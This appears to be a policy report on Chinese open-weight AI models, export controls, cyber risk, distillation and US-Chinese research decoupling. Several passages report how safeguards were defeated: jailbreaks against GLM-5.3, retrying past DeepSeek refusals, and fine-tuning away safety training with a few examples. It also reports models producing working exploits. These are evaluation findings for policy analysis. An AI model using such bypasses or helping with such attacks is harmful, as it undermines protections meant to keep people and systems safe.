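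*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) gives the state more credit. It concludes that state support played a substantial role in the success of open-weight models, but was not the only cause and may not continue. The two accounts are compatible if the government mainly offered political approval. A company that published its best model in 2025 could be fairly sure of official praise, but it still had to pay for its own chips.

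### How widely people use the models

Qwen has the largest following by one common measure, the number of models derived from it. Developers had uploaded more than 100,000 of these to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, by March 2026, according to Luong. Such counts show that people find a model worth adapting, but one person can upload dozens of nearly identical versions, and many uploads may never have a user.

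Downloads are just as hard to interpret, because a model family's share of downloads does not equal its share of users. A testing system may download the same file every night, while a hosting company can download it once and serve a million people. Traffic on OpenRouter, where Chinese open models do well, is a closer measure of actual use, but it covers only one marketplace.

In a 2026 study, Jin and colleagues combined several measures to examine whether American efforts to keep advanced technology from China coincided with the growth of China's open AI ecosystem. They counted forks, the copies programmers make of projects on the code-sharing website GitHub, in the weeks around four American decisions: the law subsidising American chip factories in August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared projects related to language models with other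 projects, and compared activity associated with China to activity associated with the United States.

The jump in Chinese forks around these dates is the study's most striking result, but the method for assigning forks to countries is crude. Jin and colleagues counted forks made up to and including hour 17 of the day as Chinese and later ones as American. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, a fork made in Berlin at noon counts as Chinese, and so does one made in New York at ten in the morning.

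The Chinese window is also longer, at 18 hours compared with 6 for the American one. That could explain part of the roughly twelvefold gap between the two increases, but probably not all of it. Some of the rest could come from Europe or India. The same method also produced the finding that people in both countries took up new open models equally fast, but that growth continued for longer in China.

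The evidence from research papers is firmer because the study used the authors' institutions. Researchers in China and the United States mentioned Chinese open models in titles and abstracts at broadly similar rates. Among papers by company researchers, each country's firms slightly favored models from their own country. Mentions are an imperfect measure of use, since a paper may name Qwen only for comparison or rely on it throughout without naming it in the abstract.

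American patents, by contrast, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that company lawyers prefer not to disclose Chinese technology, which would mean patents understate how much American firms use it. Publication delays may also explain the difference. American patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so one filed in the week of R1's release would not have appeared until July 2026.

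The study supports the claim that Chinese open models spread widely while the United States was tightening its controls. It gives much less support to the idea that the controls led Chinese companies to publish their models. Forks reflect the choices of people who copy software, not those of Alibaba or DeepSeek. Both governments also had policies favouring open source before the controls began.

### Xi's speech and the rules on content

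The day after Moonshot released K3, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. His speech, published in English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said that AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, apparently referring to American restrictions, and ended with a call to keep improving measures against loss of control.

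Some observers took the first passage as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, partly because the wording is old. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed. Pairing openness with control follows a formula Xi has used since 2014, in which development is the foundation of security and security the precondition of development. Under China's regulation on generative AI, the state must likewise give development and security equal weight. On Webster's reading, Xi restated the conflict between the two goals without settling it.

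"Control" can also mean several things. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, writes that it could refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She notes that the speech contained Xi's first known warning about losing control of AI specifically, but doubts that Chinese leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry about systems that pursue their own goals. Schaefer expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

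Political control, the most familiar of these, has so far coexisted with open release. China's content rules apply to services offered to the public in China, and developers comply partly by training the model and partly by filtering the service. A downloaded model keeps the effects of that training, including its answers on politically sensitive subjects, but comes without the filters. Users with enough skill and computing power can retrain it to answer differently, though most will probably leave it as it is. Taiwan is developing a language model on local data partly to avoid depending on Chinese ones.

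Chinese dissidents could in theory run an uncensored version of a published model at home. Webster doubts that this worries Beijing much. Anyone who wants to reach a large audience in China has to use platforms that verify users' identities and monitor their posts. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

### Companies begin to close

In spring 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its cloud, and Z.ai announced that GLM-5-Turbo would be closed. ChinaTalk attributed these decisions to the companies' need for money. It said that Chinese laboratories could not spend tens of billions of dollars as the American leaders did, and that open releases earned them goodwill but not the money to pay for data centres. It expected the companies to close their strongest models and keep releasing smaller open ones to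 win customers abroad.

Over the next few months, however, DeepSeek published V4, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, Moonshot published K3, and Alibaba again released the weights of its top model with Qwen 3.8. But in mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, Bloomberg reported. Alibaba seems to decide model by model, so a single release is weak evidence of its long-term plans.

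The financial pressure ChinaTalk described remains, and it grows as models get larger. A start-up might publish one expensive model to make its name, but doing so every year requires income. Revenue-sharing licences are an attempt to raise that income while keeping the weights open. Moonshot can keep publishing if hosting companies pay, but if they switch to a free competitor to avoid the fee, it will have a much stronger case for offering a closed service.

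### Beijing considers limits

The Chinese government is mainly worried about hacking. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the proposed limits to the American controls on Anthropic's models a month earlier. Chinese officials had seen what Claude Mythos could do, and a Chinese model with the same abilities could be used to attack power grids in China as easily as in the United States.

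In August, Cheung and Wang described an emerging policy of "tiered governance". Under it, developers could release basic models freely, the government would review frontier models for security, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. On 1 October, the China analyst Ryan Fedasiuk wrote for the American Enterprise Institute that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable (*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, 2026).

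Two weeks later, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft that resembles the tiers. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the ministry's Announcement No. 48, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the national catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The public could comment until 15 November. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before transferring the listed technologies abroad, and they must do so until a final catalogue takes effect.

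| Technology or activity | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
| AI that writes and mutates malicious software; core technology of models trained on sensitive national data | Export banned |
| Models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities | Export restricted, so a licence is necessary |
| Publishing restricted AI technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
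| Running a restricted model on machines abroad | Licence, near-automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own overseas cloud |
| Foreign use through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

Chan (2026) reports the size limit in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* and notes that both Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max exceed it. The state news agency Xinhua quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying of open-source releases that companies could basically export as soon as they file. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the exemption for APIs would let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while officials gain more oversight of transfers.

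In June, the US government treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's models as requiring a licence. The Chinese draft covers the transfer of the technology itself but not remote use, which suits Chinese companies that want to sell services abroad. If the Chinese government ever stopped granting open-source licences automatically, however, foreigners would be left with API access, which a Chinese company or the government could cut off.

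For now the draft restricts very little. Catherine Thorbecke's column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of models but is not doing so yet. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the comment period, so the registration rule did not prevent at least one leading release.

A developer could also stay below the limit of 2 trillion parameters and still publish a model as capable as a restricted one, if GLM-5.4 outperforms its size by as much as Z.ai claims. The clause on world-leading abilities could cover such models, but officials would need a reliable way to measure those abilities. CNAS warns that such judgments will sometimes be wrong, and that a dangerous model that passes the test would then spread worldwide.

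### Will the releases continue?

Webster argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided whether to keep letting companies publish model weights. The government could stop any Chinese company from doing so, but it had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently considered the risks acceptable. Webster expects them to intervene only when a danger they cannot reduce in other ways outweighs the benefits to China's economy and reputation.

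He thinks hacking could bring them to that point, but a capable model alone might not. An attacker also needs skill and a great deal of computing power, and the states that have both can already threaten Chinese networks. A demonstration that a model could help make a biological weapon might also alarm officials, but they could order developers to remove dangerous material from the training data rather than ban open weights.

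Webster also suggests that China can wait to restrict open releases because it is behind. If advanced AI causes a new kind of problem, American companies will probably encounter it first, and Chinese officials could then block the next open release. He cites a common Silicon Valley estimate that the best Chinese open models trail American models by about six months. Raschka's comparison put the gap at 93 days in early December, which would leave officials about half as much time to notice a problem, agree on a response and stop a release.

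Fedasiuk and Webster disagree less than their titles suggest. Fedasiuk's forecast concerns the most powerful models, and the October draft singles out the same group for licensing. Webster's view that the government is undecided also fits the draft, which would let the government refuse licences for open releases but says it will grant them almost automatically. The draft is evidence against reading Xi's speech as a lasting commitment to openness.

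Small and medium-sized Chinese models will probably remain open, since they win customers, help domestic chipmakers and fall below the proposed size limit. The largest models are much less certain to stay open, because they cost the most to give away and officials worry about them most. Either companies or the government could stop their release, and companies might well do so first.

Neither can take back models that are already public. A university in Nairobi that has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using and adapting it as long as it had the hardware. But if K3's successors were closed, the university would gradually fall behind unless it found another open model or became a customer of an American or Chinese service.

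## Can a published model be kept from rivals, and what would restricting it cost?

No government can keep a published model from its rivals for long, because the weights are an ordinary file. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 with 320 billion parameters and a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the file is 320 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. A government therefore has to act before publication or restrict something else, such as the machines that run the model. Both approaches also affect the many people who use open models for ordinary work.

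### Why publication is permanent

A developer can screen requests, close accounts and withdraw a model only while the model runs on machines the developer controls. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai tried to protect GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring. They can also undo the training in minutes with a few dozen examples, according to AISI research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

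Often an attacker does not need to retrain the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models that had their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but AISI got similar results with earlier open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got around the refusals by trying again a few times.

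Closed models can also lose their safeguards. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can inspect the examples customers upload and delete any altered model it finds. It could do neither if the altered model were on a private server.

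Licence terms are hard to enforce too. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that Meta's models allegedly ended up in Chinese military projects even though the licence prohibited military use. They add that well-intentioned users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

### What users gain from the weights

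Users of an open model gain much of the control its developer gives up. A hospital can run the model on its own servers without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer cannot alter or retire the version the hospital has tested. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 in June, its customers lost the model that evening. A firm with its own copy of an open model does not face that risk. Researchers also need weights for some safety work, including part of AISI's. According to Mozilla, farmers in East Africa can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

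Open models are usually cheaper as well. AISI compared prices for hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These are the developers' advertised prices, and a user who runs a model privately has to buy or rent the machines. Low prices also help attackers, who may want to run the same task thousands of times.

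Nobody has a good estimate of what open-weight models are worth to an economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of them and relied instead on research about open-source software, including a 2024 projection that such software would contribute about 2.2% of national income in the long run. The political argument for openness does not depend on such figures. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

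### How far open models trail

If open models soon match closed ones, restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from rivals only for a while. Several groups besides Raschka have measured how long. Two are government testers, AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, covers only hacking.

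| Source | Abilities compared | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
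| AISI | Hacking, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap in general capability has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The gap in hacking ability has narrowed more clearly. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

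The research group METR rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured in hours of human work. From METR's data, Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one.

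Tests with public questions may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers of both open and closed models can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the difference suggests that open models have benefited more from such training.

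The gap also depends on what each developer chose to train for. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on finding software flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Kimi K3 was strong at programming but much weaker at hacking. American testers had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

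Closed developers may keep a longer lead in skills that improve with use, because they can train directly on customer feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that this will be the first clear technical area that closed laboratories dominate, and that open models will do well in repetitive automation.

### How much time a restriction buys

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In late August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

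Epoch AI's hacking index is less favourable to GLM-5.3, placing it 6 to 7 months behind closed models. If that gap is measured from GLM-5.3's release, the model was level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The two results can both be right, because building an exploit is only part of what such an index covers.

The gap was about as long for the next generation of models. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners on 9 June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days later, on 4 November. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

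Anthropic's partners used the first of these intervals to find thousands of serious flaws, but flaws must also be repaired, and many organisations install updates slowly. A restriction of four or five months therefore helps a software company that can ship a repair in a week much more than it helps a hospital with equipment that it updates once a year.

### Distillation

One way to catch up with a closed model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. A developer typically sends the closed model a very large number of questions through its API, stores the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The original weights stay secret, but some of the abilities carry over at far less than the original cost.

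American developers have repeatedly accused Chinese ones of training models on their models' outputs without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Later that year Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by export controls.

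DeepSeek has denied the main charge, that R1 learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. Its researchers told reviewers this in documents that accompanied *Nature*'s paper on R1 in September 2025. They acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. By this account, DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's outputs without querying OpenAI's models. Defenders of the Chinese companies also point out that American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission.

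Distillation is hard to tell from ordinary use. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Many legitimate customers also store a model's answers, for example to compare them with a competitor's. The evidence is usually a pattern across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of questions built on the same template. Only the company that runs the model can see these patterns, so outsiders cannot verify much of the accusation.

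In 2026 American developers searched harder for coordinated accounts, checked customers' identities more strictly and shared information about suspected copying. Some also show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full text is especially useful for training other models. These measures make copying slower and more expensive, but they also put honest customers through more checks and give researchers less to study.

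Distillation might explain Kimi K3's uneven abilities. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and similar tasks. Claude's safeguards block many hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had fewer answers about hacking to copy. Distillation is a poor explanation for GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits, because Mythos Preview was never open to the public, so Z.ai could hardly have queried it on a large scale.

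### Marginal risk

Supporters of open models often say that critics blame a release for harm that was possible anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this objection into a test of marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. The analyst names a specific threat, then works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst next examines any evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily defences could adapt, and finally states what remains uncertain.

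Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). For about $1,000 of computing, it built an attack that could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords as soon as a web page loaded.

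Skilled people could already do this, and the delay between publishing a repair and shipping it is a well-known weakness. A closed model might also do it if someone got past its safeguards. The open model makes it cheaper, requires less expertise, and doesn't depend on an account that someone could close. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could remove much of the added risk by shipping repairs sooner after it publishes them, but a water utility with old control software has no such quick remedy.

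Evidence of actual harm is harder to find. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for a ban. A wave of critical software flaws followed later that month, including two in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Lambert described this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

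The PHP flaws are weak evidence against open weights, though, because the researchers who found them used models from OpenAI and Google, The Next Web reported. The lack of attributed attacks isn't strong evidence for open weights either, since attackers rarely reveal which model they used. So far the experiments show that open models make some attacks cheaper, but the public record doesn't show how many attacks have resulted.

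The marginal-risk test also has a weakness when releases follow each other quickly. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2. If each new model gains six steps over the last, open models will complete the whole attack within a few releases, even though no single release added much. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do before any open model was good at hacking, would avoid this problem. Özcan and colleagues go further and argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, because nobody can reverse the release that causes it.

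### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but this had a limited effect on the model's hacking ability. The Next Web reported in October that the model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal and 33% for its predecessor. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor.

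Removing dangerous texts from training data probably would not work well against hacking, which draws on general skills. A model that can read a large program, notice a mistake and test its own code has most of what it needs to attack software, even if it has never read a guide to doing so. The method works better for specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models then resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts.

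Moonshot still gave up 9.5 points on a test that customers and journalists watch, which suggests that its concern about misuse was at least partly sincere. But AISI tested the filtered model and found it about equal to Mythos 5.

### What governments could do

A government could require developers to get a licence before publishing a model. American export law generally does not cover information that is already public, and the Diffusion Rule's controls on weights, which the government repealed in November, never applied to open models. A new rule could set a threshold of size or tested ability, as China's October draft does. The main drawback for Washington is that such a rule would bind American developers, while the strongest open models come from China. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work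 if they apply at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint, since a Chinese laboratory needs them to train its next model.

After a Chinese model is published, a government can still forbid its agencies to use it or forbid cloud companies to offer it. The think tank CNAS makes the security case in *Red Lines* (2026), which counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls those systems a serious and growing threat to the United States. Such rules make sense if the worry is hidden flaws or dependence on a Chinese supplier. They do little about misuse, because a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group can run the model on its own machines. The rules would mostly affect American companies that chose a Chinese model for its price.

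A complete ban would have to cover private copies too, and officials would struggle to detect a model running on an office computer. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

Staged release is a compromise between publishing a model at once and never publishing it. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model in steps, with each step depending on tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access to their most capable hacking models and have set no date for publishing them.

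Two weeks is much shorter than the four or five months that Anthropic's restriction provided. A longer first stage would give defenders more time, but a competitor may publish while the company waits. Özcan and colleagues note that no common standard exists, so one developer can publish what another considers too dangerous. Staged release would therefore work best if the American and Chinese governments both required it and tied the length of each stage to test results.

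The United States could also support American open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more of them, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours caution. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, gives companies an American alternative, although it is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. More American open models would reduce dependence on China but not the danger of misuse, because nobody can recall a published American model either.

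### Speech, enforcement and sovereignty

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish a model's weights could violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building the constitutional protections into any licensing system. The closest precedent is the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that the rule unlawfully restrained speech, but it withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

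A court might treat weights more like a machine than a text, because programmers read source code to learn how something works but nobody reads billions of weights for their meaning. Researchers do study weights, however, and their papers are plainly speech. A system with short deadlines, published criteria and a quick appeal to a judge would have a better chance in court than one that lets officials delay a release indefinitely.

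One objection to restrictions is that they push people towards channels that are harder to monitor. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. If governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to informal copies and to suppliers outside Western rules. A supporter of restrictions can reply that a rule can be useful without stopping everyone. The largest models need expensive machines, so limits on a few dozen hosting companies would reach most users. This reply is weaker for a model the size of GLM-5.3, because it fits on a single server with eight modern chips.

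Restrictions would do the most harm in countries that cannot train a frontier model. Gomes regards open weights as one of the few practical ways for the global South to build its own AI capacity, because someone else has already paid for the training. An American ban on publishing weights would leave a Brazilian ministry to choose between a Chinese open model and a foreign API. Gomes would rather put the controls in the chips, which could limit large unapproved workloads and keep a verifiable record of what they run. An international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites would oversee the controls. Gomes acknowledges difficulties, including the many chips already in use without such features and the danger to civil liberties. China would also have to build the controls into Huawei's chips.

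The same countries would suffer from misuse, and often have fewer people to repair the damage. A hospital in Recife could use a free model to summarise medical records, but a criminal could use another free model to lock those records. Early access for defenders would help, but Brazil was not among the 14 countries that press reports named when Anthropic expanded its programme for Mythos Preview. If a staged release gave Brazilian hospitals and utilities the same head start as American ones, the only drawback for Brazil would be a delay, but at present the developers and their governments choose who gets early access.

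## Has AI research itself split into national camps?

Knowledge about AI also crosses borders through papers and people. American and Chinese researchers write fewer papers together than expected given the size of their research systems, and the shortfall has grown. They still read much of the same published work, but the leading companies publish less of their research.

### A map of joint papers

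*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and 1.24 million other papers that cite them. For each year, it built two networks of countries, one showing how many papers each pair wrote together and the other how often they cited each other.

Raw counts of joint papers are misleading because large countries have many with almost everyone. In 2021, Italy had 198 joint papers with France, while Tunisia had only 52. But France accounted for 15% of Tunisia's international papers and 5% of Italy's.

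Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each count with what chance would produce, using 500 random versions of each year's network. Each version kept every country's number of partners and joint papers roughly the same but distributed the papers among partners at random. A pair's z-score is the real count minus the average random count, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the random counts. If two countries wrote 150 joint papers, and the random versions average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, their z-score is 2.5. The researchers call a tie significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021.

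By this test, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries in the Americas, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had significant ties with 17, mostly neighbours and old partners such as Vietnam and Pakistan. The tie between the United States and China was not significant. Their researchers have written more papers together than those of any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number kept rising, but the number expected by chance rose faster. Citations between the two countries show the same pattern.

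The study also sorted the 30 most productive countries by how their ties with the two powers changed between 2000 and 2021.

| Direction of change | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Towards both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands |
| Towards China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
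| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

These groups show the direction of change rather than how close the countries are. India moved away from the United States but still had a significant tie with it at the end. Some placements depend on the method. Under a variant of the random model, Australia moves towards both powers and Russia moves away from the United States. Britain, Germany and the five countries in the last row stay in the same groups.

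The data on joint papers end in 2021, before the American chip controls and ChatGPT, so the study cannot show how either affected research. The divergence began in the 2000s, long before the American government treated AI as a race, so recent policy cannot have started it. Joint papers are also a crude measure of cooperation, because a minor contribution counts as much as years of shared work, while conversations and shared code do not count. The random model ignores distance and language, which probably help explain China's strong ties with its neighbours.

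### Do other measures agree?

Some counts seem to show close cooperation. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) cites Georgetown University data showing more than 46,000 joint American and Chinese AI papers in a decade, the most for any two countries. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that China was the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union in data up to 2024. These findings are compatible with Gallo and colleagues' results, because two countries that produce so much research can publish thousands of joint papers and still collaborate less than chance would predict.

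Studies that track the relationship over time mostly find a decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers and call the years since 2022 a "strategic bifurcation". By their measure, the partnership peaked in 2019, but Gallo and colleagues' raw count was still rising in 2021. The two studies used different databases, so the exact peak is uncertain.

*US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, also puts the peak in US-Chinese collaboration at 2019, for 74 technologies including AI. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by 2024. ASPI also calculates "collaboration intensity", which divides the number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' output (the square root of their product). Intensity halves if Chinese output quadruples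 while American output and the number of joint papers stay the same, so a fall in intensity doesn't necessarily mean less collaboration.

Growth inside China therefore explains part of the decline. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022. The share fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If governments had mainly cut ties in militarily useful fields, one would expect the larger drop in engineering. But visa delays and the pandemic affected every field, so broad policies could still have contributed. Scientific American reports that the decline up to 2023 came mainly from papers with American co-authors. That suggests politics played a part, although the United States was also China's largest partner, so a general decline could also have reduced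 American co-authorship the most.

Cross-border citation has held up better than cross-border co-authorship. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) finds that Chinese scientists' preference for citing Chinese work has weakened for two decades and is not significantly stronger than the home preference of scientists in other major countries. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that Chinese AI patents have much closer citation ties to American AI patents than other Chinese patents do.

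However, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* that Chinese scientists are far more inclined to cite American research than Americans are to cite Chinese work, and that Americans show almost no such tendency. The study covers all sciences up to 2022. If AI follows the same pattern, this imbalance may explain why Gallo and colleagues, who added citations in both directions together, found a growing shortfall.

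### Where researchers go

Most leading Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to China and 3 had gone elsewhere.

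Fewer new researchers seem to be coming from China. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the American share of the top authors in these samples fell from 59% to 42%, while the Chinese share rose from 11% to 28%. The 89% fall in AI talent moving to the United States is weaker evidence of this, because Stanford HAI took it from a dataset that covers talent outside China.

China can also train frontier researchers without American help. The Hoover Institution (2026) traced 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 with known careers, 145 had never held a position outside China. Among those who had worked abroad, 70% ended up in China.

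The Hoover figures and the finding that 87 of 100 stayed in America don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups were chosen differently. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States, while a list of DeepSeek's authors naturally includes many who returned to China and few who stayed abroad. Neither study therefore gives a return rate for all Chinese AI researchers.

### Visas, grants and travel permits

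In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that at first mainly prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. In these years, many high-profile cases against Chinese researchers collapsed. Chinese students also faced long visa delays while officials discussed banning them. The initiative ended in 2022, but its effects have lasted. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, says in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

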